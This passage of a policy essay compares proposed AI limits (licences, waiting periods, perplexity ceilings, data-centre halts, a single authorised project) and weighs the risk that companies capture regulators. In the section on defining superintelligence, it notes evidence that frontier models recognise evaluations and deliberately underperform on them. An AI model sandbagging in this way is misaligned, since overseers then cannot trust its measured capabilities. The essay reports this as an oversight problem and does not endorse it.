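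OpenAI's recent history may offer a small example of a stall ending in the kind of jump that Belrose predicted. Cotra and colleagues found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and unused computing power all at once. The commenter treats this as the default explanation and does not claim to have proved it. Even if this explanation is right, OpenAI's competitors were free to train throughout those two years, so the episode doesn't show who would come out ahead after a pause that stopped them too.

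## Which kinds of limit would shield existing leaders?

A cap on training runs is one way to restrain AI developers, but most of the limits that companies and politicians argued over in 2026 take other forms. The table compares five of them by who may still build frontier models, who bears the fixed costs, which existing assets gain value because they are hard to add to, and whether a newcomer can still reach the frontier. The first row, for comparison, is a ban on superintelligence with no exemptions.

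| Limit | Who may still act | Fixed costs | Existing assets that gain value | Entry at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban that exempts nobody | Everyone below the banned level | Almost none | Today's best models, slightly | Closed to all above the banned level |
| Licence or mandatory test | Whoever passes | Tests, paperwork and months of delay | Models already approved | Open, but slower and dearer |
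| Waiting period | Everyone | Almost none | Older models, as research tools | Open |
| Perplexity ceiling | Everyone, up to the ceiling | Measuring and checking | Models already past the ceiling, if exempt | Open up to the ceiling |
| Halt to new data centres | Anyone who can find computing power | None directly, but renters pay more | Every existing AI data centre | Legal but expensive |
| Single authorised project | One organisation | Paid by its member governments | The project's own models | Closed to all but one |

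The ban does little to protect the leading developers because no one yet has the kind of AI it forbids. Their current models would go out of date more slowly, but no company would hold an approval or a building that its competitors could not get.

### Licences and mandatory tests

Amodei's aviation-style plan of June 2026 would let the government block or recall a model that failed outside tests. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) notes that he limited this power to four dangers and asked for safeguards against political favouritism. His November outline would give the government more power. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) reports that government agencies or organisations they license would test frontier models. The government could then stop a company from training a model, using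 it internally or selling it.

A rule that restricted internal use as well as sales would be harder on the leaders than one that blocked only sales. A leading company can use its best model for its own research before selling it. A sales-only rule would leave that advantage in place while keeping a newcomer from its first customers.

Delay could easily cost newcomers more than fees do. If approval took three months, Anthropic could keep selling its approved models during that time, while a startup that spends $10 million a month and has nothing approved would have to raise another $30 million before its first sale. Anthropic might also win approval faster, because some evaluators would already know its systems. In October it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

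Tests could also help newcomers win over cautious customers. Website owners worried about the EU's data protection law tended to keep their large vendors, but a small AI developer could show a cautious hospital that its model had passed the same published tests as Anthropic's. Drug approval works partly like this. Doctors prescribe medicines from companies they know nothing about because a regulator has examined the medicines.

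State legislators have tried to spare small firms. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and places its heavier duties only on developers with revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models, but the amended law uses California's revenue threshold.

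A startup that has raised $2 billion and sold nothing would escape the heavier duties under a revenue test, but the original New York bill would have covered it once it had spent $100 million on training. A revenue test is better for competition than a spending test because a challenger can reach the frontier before the full duties apply, but it is worse for safety because a model can be dangerous before it has any customers.

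Startups have more to fear from a computing threshold with no revenue test. A draft bill circulating in Congress in October 2026, which Sacks attributed to Anthropic, would have treated models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. In a post that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He has a point about the number, because renting the chips for a run of that size would cost about $5.6 million at 2025 prices if they ran efficiently. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, the same run would cost about $760,000 five years later.

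A threshold defined by distance from the frontier would avoid the problem. Amodei's November outline would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Lawfare notes that he has also repeatedly urged legislators to reduce the burden on smaller companies that are not near it. But legislators have to turn "near the frontier" into a test that a court can apply, and the easiest test to write is a fixed number of FLOP.

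A licence would also be more valuable if it protected a company from lawsuits, because unapproved competitors would lack that protection. Amodei rejects this idea, writing that complying with AI legislation "should not protect AI companies from liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). His statement answers part of Erickson's complaint that the September essay had left liability out.

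Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. Mowshowitz agrees, and would let federal law override state law only on the specific matters it already covers. Their position guards against a weak federal law, but it could multiply fixed costs. A large company can hire people to follow every state's rules, while a small one might decide not to sell in some states. Size exemptions would limit the damage only if each state adopted them.

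### Waiting 60 days or 14

The most novel rule in Amodei's November outline concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to help build better ones. After training a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities", a company would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. The wait would be "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and an agency could lengthen it substantially (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Parekh notes that its safety and security researchers may use a new model immediately.

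Amodei has said that Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would not constrain the companies catching up. The waiting period is specific enough to check that claim, and whether it holds depends on which models have to wait. Suppose a leader finishes a model on day 0 and a follower finishes an equally good one 90 days later. The table shows when each company could start using its own model for research.

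| Rule | Leader | Follower | Leader's head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting period | Day 0 | Day 90 | 90 days |
| 14 days, adopted by the leader alone | Day 14 | Day 90 | 76 days |
| 60 days for each company's new model | Day 60 | Day 150 | 90 days |
| 60 days, only for models that advance the frontier | Day 60 | Day 90 | 30 days |
| 90 days, only for models that advance the frontier | Day 90 | Day 90 | None |

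Anthropic's self-imposed waiting period applies to models that advance the frontier. If Congress copied that wording, a competitor's model that only matched the leader's would be exempt, and the leader would lose most of its head start. The wording in Amodei's legislative outline, "significantly greater capabilities", is less clear. It could mean greater than any existing model's or greater than those of the company's own last model. If it means the latter, every frontier company would have to wait and their order would stay the same.

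The rule would also leave a company free to sell its new model during the wait, so it would do less harm to a company short of money than an approval process that delays sales. A smaller developer that was not building a frontier model could even use the leader's model for research before the leader's own scientists could. The leader could prevent this by delaying the release, or by forbidding customers to use the model to develop competing ones, as the large developers' terms of service generally do.

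The wait also wouldn't slow a leader's research much. Suppose its previous model makes its scientists 1.8 times as productive as they would be without AI, and its new model would make them twice as productive. In 60 days with the old model, they would do as much as in 54 days with the new one, so the company would lose six days' work. It would lose more if each model were far better than the last, or if the losses compounded over several generations of models.

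Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate the cumulative effect of a wait at each AI model generation. In their forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because research continued with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Häggström estimated 84 days for the 14-day wait by multiplying 14 days by six generations, on the deliberately generous assumption that all progress stops during each wait. All three delays are far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing would provide.

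These estimates also show how much of its lead a company could lose by waiting alone. In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A 37-day delay would use up part of a lead that size, and a 126-day delay could use up all of it. Häggström thinks Anthropic should accept that loss, and complains that the company will not adopt the longer wait without guarantees that its competitors will do the same.

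Large companies can probably absorb a delay best, since they have other useful work for their staff. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to move people to security work. By the end of November, it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A long wait would be riskiest for a company that planned to go straight to superintelligence without selling anything first, because it would have no other business to support it. Safe Superintelligence, a startup co-founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, announced such a plan in 2024.

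Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to The Straits Times. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster. But one morning's price is even weaker evidence than the studies of tobacco shares, and Amodei's essay also contained plans for the whole industry, so we cannot tell from the rise what investors thought of the delay.

A ban on superintelligence would permanently stop the leader at a stated level, whereas a waiting period would only slow its progress toward that level. Even the stricter reading of Amodei's rule therefore keeps the leaders in the same order but does not protect any of them from a newcomer that finds a better method.

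### A ceiling on perplexity

The conditional limit proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, relies mainly on perplexity, a score closely related to pretraining loss. If a model assigns probability *p* to the piece of text that actually comes next, its loss on that piece is −ln *p*. Averaging this over a long text gives the loss *L*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A perplexity of 2 means the model is about as unsure of what comes next as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

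Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. These figures are presumably losses, because perplexity cannot fall below 1. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, they correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 and below about 2.2 for the latest models.

Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start, and the effect on competition depends almost entirely on those two choices. Suppose the companies set the limit at a loss of 0.85 and exempted existing models. If governments made the agreement binding, OpenAI would already have models beyond the limit that nobody else could lawfully match. With a limit of 0.75, OpenAI might reach it first, but it would then have to stop while the others caught up.

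A perplexity ceiling would let followers catch up faster than a fixed cap on computing power set at the leader's level would. The leader could keep improving its model under the cap by using better algorithms, but any improvement in prediction would count toward the ceiling, whether it came from more chips, better data or a new algorithm. In the earlier example, the ceiling would cut the follower's wait from 4.2 years to 2.1, if perplexity captured everything that makes a model useful.

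It does not, as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan pointed out in his December reply. He also argued that the measure is easy to game and would push developers towards reinforcement learning. To stay under a ceiling, a company might make its model predict text slightly worse than it could, for example by leaving certain material out of pretraining and teaching it in a later stage that the measure ignores. Auditors would have to examine the whole training process to catch this, so a rule that seems to need only one number would require something like the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan.

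The leaders can also outspend their followers on reinforcement learning, so the ceiling would narrow the gap between them less than one would expect from the 2.1 years.

Amodei's fifth principle is also a conditional ceiling. According to Parekh, it would use capability thresholds to stop companies from training or deploying models whose safety and security had not improved to match. If an authority lifted either ceiling for one company at a time, it could work like a licence, and the company with the largest safety team would usually qualify first. If the ceiling rose for everyone as soon as someone had demonstrated a reliable method, and the inventor had to publish that method, followers could use it too.

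A voluntary ceiling would also give existing leaders limited protection because it would bind only the companies that signed it. A startup or a Chinese developer that had not signed could lawfully overtake them. A legal ban on superintelligence would at least stop domestic companies that had not volunteered.

### A halt to new data centres

Sanders worked with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on a bill in March 2026 that would restrict buildings and equipment rather than models. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) would stop the construction of new AI data centres and the upgrading of existing ones, though existing ones could keep operating. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define, and any site above 20 megawatts that has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware.

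Limits are most likely to produce scarcity profits, like those from pollution quotas, when they restrict something customers already buy and leave the existing supply with its current owners. A ban on superintelligence would not restrict anything customers already buy.

For example, suppose customers would want twice as much computing power next year at today's price, but nobody can add any. If each 1% rise in price reduced use by 1%, the price would double. If it reduced use by 2%, the price would rise by about 41%. An owner who rents out 100,000 H100 chips around the clock at $2 an hour each earns about $1.75 billion a year. If the price doubled, the owner would earn another $1.75 billion a year without buying more chips.

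New York City did something similar when it capped the number of yellow cabs in 1937. By 2014, a permit for one cab sold for more than $1 million. Ride-hailing apps then supplied rides outside the cap, and the permits lost most of their value. Foreign data centres might likewise supply computing power outside a cap, because customers can rent it over the internet.

The bill would partly block that competition. It would ban exports of American chips and computers for AI data centres to any country without laws comparable to those it calls on Congress to pass. Few if any countries have such laws, so foreign builders would have to rely on chips made outside American control. Existing data centres abroad would also become more valuable, because new ones would be harder to build.

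The ban on upgrades would hurt data centre owners. A data centre that could not replace its chips would fall behind foreign competitors that could, and it would lose capacity as its equipment wore out. Because the bill uses the word "proceed", it would also stop projects already under way, which would hurt companies that had borrowed heavily to expand. Mark Zuckerberg's planned data centre in Louisiana, which the bill describes as the size of Manhattan, would presumably be one of the projects stopped.

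The companies with the best models would not necessarily benefit most. Google owns many of its data centres, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power and would have to pay more when their contracts ran out. A startup could still lawfully train a model of any size, but it would have to outbid established companies for chips and might have to rent them from a competitor.

The shortage would also have no fixed end, because the halt would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met a list of conditions, with one of those laws expressly ending the halt. The first condition is federal approval of AI products before their release. The others include sharing the industry's wealth with the public, preventing job losses and giving local communities a veto over new data centres. A company that survived the shortage would therefore need federal approval for its new products,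 but it would start with any advantage it had gained during the shortage.

ControlAI opposes a halt for other reasons. Leahy and Alfour argue that companies would spend the money on better algorithms instead of new data centres, and could eventually run superintelligence in the data centres they already have. Companies could also build abroad, in the United Arab Emirates or even China. Leahy and Alfour call a halt by the United States alone "unilateral disarmament" because it would weaken the country militarily and economically.

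Two of Leahy and Alfour's points bear on competition, though they make no argument about it themselves. If existing data centres can run ever more powerful models as algorithms improve, their owners would gain even more from a halt to data-centre construction. And if companies spend their construction budgets on research instead, those with the biggest budgets can hire the most researchers. A halt would thus leave the leaders free to pursue superintelligence, which a ban would forbid, while making it more expensive for anyone else to challenge them. Supporters also want a halt for reasons unrelated to competition, such as lower electricity bills, and those reasons would have to justify the harm to competition.

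### One authorised project

Some advocates of a ban on private development would let a single international organisation develop advanced AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed such an organisation in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else and share the benefits among themselves. Companies could still develop narrow AI for particular purposes.

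A moratorium that exempts one organisation would create a legal monopoly. No startup could enter at the frontier, however good its method or safe its model. A ban without exemptions would stop all developers at the same limit, but under this moratorium the exempt organisation could pass the limit, and its lead would grow for as long as the moratorium lasted. If the project succeeded, its members would own the most valuable technology in the world and have no lawful competitor.

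Today's leading developers would not necessarily benefit. If governments built the consortium from scratch and hired scientists from many countries, Anthropic and OpenAI would lose their staff and the market they had planned to dominate. Their existing models might soon seem poor compared with the consortium's, if the public could use those. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis intended the benefits to go to member states, so this version would replace the current leaders.

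Building the project out of an existing company would be quicker, but the outcome would be very different. Established firms can become part of a new monopoly, as happened in the American satellite programme. Congress created Comsat in 1962 to run the country's part of a global satellite network, and reserved half the company's stock for communications companies. AT&T, which already dominated long-distance telephone calls, bought more than a quarter of all the stock. An AI consortium that paid in stock for a leading developer's models and data centres could give that developer a similar position.

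A publicly owned project could also depend on the leading developers as suppliers. Only a few companies have experience with the largest training runs, so they would have strong bargaining power. Competitive bidding would help at the start, but less once the project was built around one contractor's software.

### Remedies

The way a testing system charges fees can strongly affect whether it removes small competitors. In the earlier example, two leaders each earned about 756 and a smaller company earned 56. A flat audit fee of 60 made the smaller company close, after which each leader kept 840. Suppose the regulator instead raised the same 180 in total by charging each company about 11.5% of its profit. The small company would pay about 6 and stay open. Each leader would pay 87 and keep about 669, about 170 less than under the flat fee. The tests could be equally strict in both cases.

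Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a more elaborate way of scaling duties, modeled on the rules that make banks hold more capital when they take more risk. Each model's score would be the effective computation used to train it, multiplied by two factors between 0 and 1: how autonomously it can act, and how widely people and other systems use it. If two equally autonomous models were trained with the same effective computation but one had only 1% of the other's reach, that model would score a hundredth as much and its developer would face lighter requirements. This would be one way to calculate the duties Ng had asked for, which grow with a company's reach. Mehta would set a minimum value for the reach factor of very capable models, so that a dangerous model with few users would not count as safe.

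Mehta expects companies to manipulate the scores, as banks have done by choosing favourable assumptions in their own risk models. International banking rules now prevent such a model from lowering a bank's measured risk below 72.5% of what the standard formula gives, so a bank that can afford a sophisticated model may still report up to 27.5% less risk than if it used the formula. To keep large AI developers from gaining a similar advantage, Mehta would have evaluators assign the factors from standard tables and require companies to publish the standard score beside their own.

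Another part of the plan could let a small company spend less on testing by giving inspectors more access. It counts the hours that experts spend attacking a model to find its faults, and an hour with full access to the model's internals counts five times as much as an hour through the ordinary public interface. Under these weights, which Mehta offers only as illustrations, a startup that gave inspectors full access could meet a given requirement with a fifth as many paid hours as one that offered only the public interface.

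Mehta also suggests free compliance software, grants for academic and non-profit developers, and regulatory "sandboxes" in which startups can test products under supervision. A shared public testing laboratory would go further by moving much of the fixed cost from developers to taxpayers. It would help newcomers only if it had enough staff, because a startup could be worse off waiting a year for a free test than paying for an expensive one next week. Reserving some places for first-time applicants would address this problem.

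Sunset dates, on which a rule expires unless legislators renew it, would limit how long any advantage could last. Mehta recommends them mainly as protection against governments that misuse their powers over AI companies. They suit licensing, since legislators could check how many newcomers had won approval before deciding whether to renew the rule. They are riskier for a halt or a cap, because the companies with the most chips would gain the most on the day it ended, and a company that expected it to lapse could spend the years before then preparing. Relaxing the limit gradually would reduce that advantage.

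Legislators could also refuse to exempt existing models. Under a testing law, the regulator could give each existing model a date by which it had to pass the same tests as a new one, starting with the most capable. This would avoid withdrawing every product at once, which would hurt users. The leading developers would then have to queue for approval too, and would have a reason to want the queue to move quickly.

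Where a limit makes existing assets scarce, the government can tax some of the resulting profit. In 1990 the United States began taxing CFCs, partly to recover the windfall that producers stood to make as the permitted supply shrank. A halt to new data centres could include a similar tax on the rise in rental prices, and the revenue could pay for computing power for universities and startups. Owners would still have data centres that nobody else could build, but they would have less reason to lobby to keep the halt in place.

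## Could AI companies capture the body that enforces a ban?

Taxes on windfalls and fair audit fees work only if the people who administer them want them to work. A ban that at first works against the leading developers could end up benefiting them, because an agency would have to define the ban's terms, grant exemptions and hire experts in the technology. Erickson predicted a similar outcome for an approval agency.

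Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding test for claims of capture. Anyone making such a claim should show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this change and caused much of it. An industry's gain from a rule proves little, since nearly every rule benefits somebody. Critics often quote an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of railroad regulation, predicting that the regulator would increasingly take the railroads' view as it got older. Carpenter and Moss object that the letter shows only what one interested lawyer expected. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, Erickson's example, probably comes closer to passing their test than any other American case,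 but they have doubts even about that one. They admit that such a strict standard may miss some real capture.

Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose the danger a ban prevents is worth 100 to the public, and the products lost to it are worth 60. If companies weaken the ban so that its benefit falls by 25, the public still gains 15. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture, and would repair the rule. If the benefit falls by 50, the public is 10 worse off than with no ban. They call this strong capture, and would repeal the rule or start again. Someone who thinks superintelligence is very dangerous can tolerate a lot of weak capture, but a ban that fails to stop the one company about to build it loses nearly all its value.

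Researchers know less about regulatory capture than the frequent accusations of it suggest. In a 2006 review, the economist Ernesto Dal Bó called evidence on its causes and consequences "scarce". Moss and Carpenter later broadly agreed in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the concluding chapter of their book, and they suspect that strong capture is quite rare.

### How companies influence a regulator

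Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture because the subject is technical, the stakes are high and a few large firms hold most of the power. Metcalf is warning about what could happen; the best source on what companies were already doing is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024). In January and February 2024, they held 17 anonymous interviews with policy experts, including a congressional staffer, academics and think-tank staff, but nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

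Agenda-setting, or influencing what policymakers regard as the problem, came up in fifteen interviews. A company might brief officials on the danger of losing to China, or publish a safety policy that legislators then use as a template. One former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, which they know far better than anyone else in the discussion. A company may have won the argument that matters most to it before an agency asks for comments on a draft.

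An agency enforcing a ban would depend on AI companies for information. The company has the model, the training records and the people who built it, so an inspector who wants to know whether a training run broke the law has to start by asking the company. McCarty's *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* models an extreme case, in which an agency can learn about what it regulates only by watching the firm's efforts to regulate itself. Reiss (2014) adds that companies share information more readily with a friendly regulator, counts this as a reason to value the relationship, and warns that the word "capture" stigmatises useful cooperation. The cooperation may be useful, but an agency that needs a company's help to detect violations also has a reason to hesitate before prosecuting it.

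Staff also move between companies and government. An official who hopes for a job at Google could favor the company without making a deal with anyone. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that officials and firms can see how others have behaved and been rewarded, so there is no agreement for rules against bribery to expose. Two of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have covered it. But an ambitious official may also try to impress future employers by doing the job well, and an agency that forbids its staff to work in the industry may find it hard to recruit people who understand AI.

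Of the ways companies could capture the agency, influence over standards is the most likely to help leading developers against those behind them. Suppose a law requires "adequate" security and the agency leaves the details to a committee. Large companies can send engineers to every meeting, and the committee may well write a standard that describes what those companies already do. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want this outcome, because it would spend little extra while its competitors had to catch up.

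Most of the experts, however, feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One thought AI companies were not yet seeking regulatory moats because they had not managed to commercialise their products, which they clearly have since done. Another thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars, which is still a good point. Most of the experts did not believe companies had already captured American AI policy.

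The counts show how many experts considered a channel important but not how well it works, and the table the experts saw may have prompted some of their answers. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, is a larger study with the same limitation. It found 249 cases that fit known patterns of corporate capture in 100 articles published around four AI policy events between 2023 and 2025. By Carpenter and Moss's test, these cases are leads that someone would still have to investigate.

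Capture that weakens a ban would entrench the leading developers only if the agency relaxed the rule for them and not for their competitors. If it stopped enforcing the ban on everyone, competitors could ignore it too, and the industry would compete as it does now. The easiest way to favor the leaders would be through exemptions, such as the one for safety tests in MIRI's draft treaty. A company with hundreds of safety researchers could present a large training run as a safety test far more convincingly than a startup could.

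Groups other than AI companies could also influence an agency. Ball notes that AI threatens universities, hospitals, lawyers and media companies, any of which might lobby a central regulator. Ball also notes that technology firms have seldom lobbied for protection from competitors in recent decades. An agency under pressure from film studios and professional associations might enforce a ban more strictly than Congress intended, which would hurt the leading developers.

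### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, along with Elon Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control:

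- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from breaking into other people's computer systems.
- A separate internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what is wrong.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. A signatory that broke its promises might be embarrassed, but the accord sets no fines and has no public enforcer. The outside auditor reports to the company's board.

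None of this meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because the accord did not divert an existing rule and Trump had already resisted new ones. But the accord is a good example of agenda-setting. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety, and they acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the accord's measures into law. If Congress does so, it may start from standards that six companies wrote. A startup would then have to pay for an internal audit team and an independent board committee, a cost Google would hardly notice. In 2024, some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed raised the same worry about the companies' earlier voluntary commitments.

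The signatories and the government don't agree on what should come next. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks, by then advising Trump again, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. If the accord takes the pressure off Congress, it will mainly postpone binding limits of any kind. That would suit a company that wants no limits, but it wouldn't in itself hold back that company's competitors.

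### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

Amodei's September essay proposed something closer to inspection. Outside evaluators, such as METR, would have ongoing access similar to that of employees. They would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and training. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for its competitors. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the bank.

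People in this position would be well placed to notice a forbidden training run, so their independence matters for a ban as well. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) doubts that it would last. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but asks who would pay the evaluators and how much. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that if evaluators earn that much from funders with a stake in Anthropic, they depend on the company's success. If they earn a fifth of that, $80,000, for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff, they will sooner or later apply to join the company. Karpf also objects that bank supervisors, unlike these evaluators, have the force of law behind them. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

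Amodei's November outline partly answers the legal objection, because its principles for legislation include embedded evaluators. A law could bar a company from expelling an evaluator or suppressing a report. Even without such a law, an evaluator who is free to publish has some power over a company preparing to go public, provided the company cannot quietly end the arrangement first.

The objection about pay is harder to answer, and Karpf's examples suggest that legal force would not be enough. Karpf compares the plan to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. American law already required Enron to have an outside auditor, but Enron chose Andersen and paid it. Bank supervisors also had legal powers before the 2008 financial crisis, but Wei and colleagues cite research finding that the supervisors had come to share the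 bankers' assumptions. They warn that the same could happen to AI auditors, who attend the same events as the people they audit.

A better arrangement would make the evaluators' pay independent of the company's goodwill. The government could fund them through a levy on every frontier developer, choose them itself and move them between companies every year or two. They would still earn less than the engineers they work beside unless Congress approved unusually high salaries, and frequent moves would leave them knowing less about each company's systems.

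### Does a flat ban leave less to capture?

Supporters of a flat ban can answer that it requires much less judgement than licensing. An agency that approves models has to decide each time whether the tests were good enough, and the company can argue its case, while the same rule applies to everybody under a ban. When Congress examined the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1975, a Justice Department official blamed "the discretion the agency has and the use of it". Mark Calabria, writing about financial regulation, puts simplicity first among the defences against capture, because complicated issues make regulators depend on the industry to explain them.

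McCarty's work gives this argument some support. A legislature that bans an activity outright does not need to give an agency delicate decisions that the agency could make only with the firm's help. But Moss and Carpenter conclude more cautiously from McCarty's analysis that relying on industry information may sometimes serve the public better than either a ban or no regulation. They also cite drug approval as a complex field in which regulation has overcome the problem.

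A ban may require fewer decisions than licensing, but each one can matter more to the companies. Suppose a licensing agency decides 40 applications a year, each worth $100 million to the applicant, while the agency enforcing a ban makes a single decision about a definition, worth $10 billion to the companies it affects. The ban leaves far fewer occasions for lobbying, but the total at stake is two and a half times as large. On the other hand, newspapers would follow that decision much more closely than any one license application. The leading developers might also disagree about the definition, since wording that suited OpenAI could stop Google.

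Defining superintelligence would be the hardest of these decisions. The published Sanders–Casar bill covers, among other things, a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, so somebody has to choose the tasks. A model that beats people at 52 of 100 tasks would be illegal. If its developer persuaded the agency to exclude six of those 52 as artificial, the model would win 46 of 94, or 49%, and become legal. The developer would know better than anyone which six to challenge. An honest agency may also get misleading test results. Mehta cites evidence that frontier models can recognise some evaluations and deliberately do badly on them.

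Trump has made the vocabulary more confusing. On the day of the accord he ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and, according to Basu, asked Congress to put the new term into law. If Congress does that, a later ban on superintelligence would need a definition that overrides the official one, or it would appear to cover every chatbot.

A computing cap avoids most of this, because an inspector can estimate a training run's size from how many chips ran and for how long. It would leave the regulator the least discretion of any limit, as long as nobody had to change it. But better algorithms would gradually make any fixed cap too high, and companies have lobbied over such numbers before. One European expert told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to raise the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as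 advanced.

Companies can also try to shift duties onto others. Some of the experts described attempts to have rules apply to the businesses that use a general-purpose model rather than to its developer. In *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) use a mathematical model to show how this could reduce safety. If the law requires a minimum safety effort from the business that adapts a model, the original developer may cut its own effort and rely on the business's, which can leave total safety lower than with no requirement. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, such a rule would be strongly captured if the developer had deliberately brought it about. A ban on building the model is much less open to this tactic because it has to apply to the developer.

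### Who decides when the ban ends?

The October 2025 statement would lift its prohibition only with scientific consensus and public support, and the industry can influence both. In ten of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues conducted, experts named academia as a channel of influence, because university researchers depend on companies for money and access to large computers. One researcher recalled asking a small group of conference-goers, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large percentage had. On public support, another expert mentioned a trade association that had spent $25 million advertising the benefits of AI.

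Whoever judges whether scientists have reached a consensus could protect a particular company by accepting its safety method as the proof they were waiting for and letting only that company proceed. As with a conditional ceiling, ending the ban for everyone at once and publishing the method would reduce this risk. A permanent ban formally avoids this decision, though a later Congress could still repeal it.

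In a comment on the LessWrong post *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo complained that people who want regulation to prevent an AI catastrophe had not thought much about how capture might make one more likely. Under MIRI's draft treaty, at least, a company that wanted a threshold raised permanently would have to persuade both the American and Chinese governments, which distrust each other. Economists have proposed a similar safeguard for domestic agencies, in which several regulators share responsibility so that a company cannot make a private deal with just one. Moss and Carpenter warn that this can backfire in a very complex field, because it spreads scarce expertise more thinly and makes each regulator more dependent on industry.

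### Safeguards and their record

The case for building expertise inside government is stronger. Moss and Carpenter describe Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's comparison of three American public health agencies with the bureau that regulates gun dealers. The health agencies had developed their own scientific expertise and were more independent of the industries they oversaw. Four agencies are a small sample, and the politics of guns differs from that of food and medicine in many other ways. Still, an agency that could train and test models on its own computers would rely much less on what AI companies told it.

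Publicity has also helped. In 1980, after national coverage of the contamination at Love Canal in New York State, Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste despite the chemical industry's vehement objections. Mine safety inspectors became more aggressive after well-publicised disasters. In both cases the harm had already happened, whereas a ban on superintelligence is meant to prevent a disaster that might leave no one alive to report it. Reporters could still cover smaller incidents, and the agency could publish every exemption it granted, with its reasons.

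Courts can strike down an agency's decision for lack of evidence, but only after the agency has made it and someone with the right to sue has challenged it. A law banning advanced AI would have to give that right to competitors and public-interest groups. Otherwise, the companies subject to the ban might be the only ones able to sue, and nobody could contest a leading developer's exemption.

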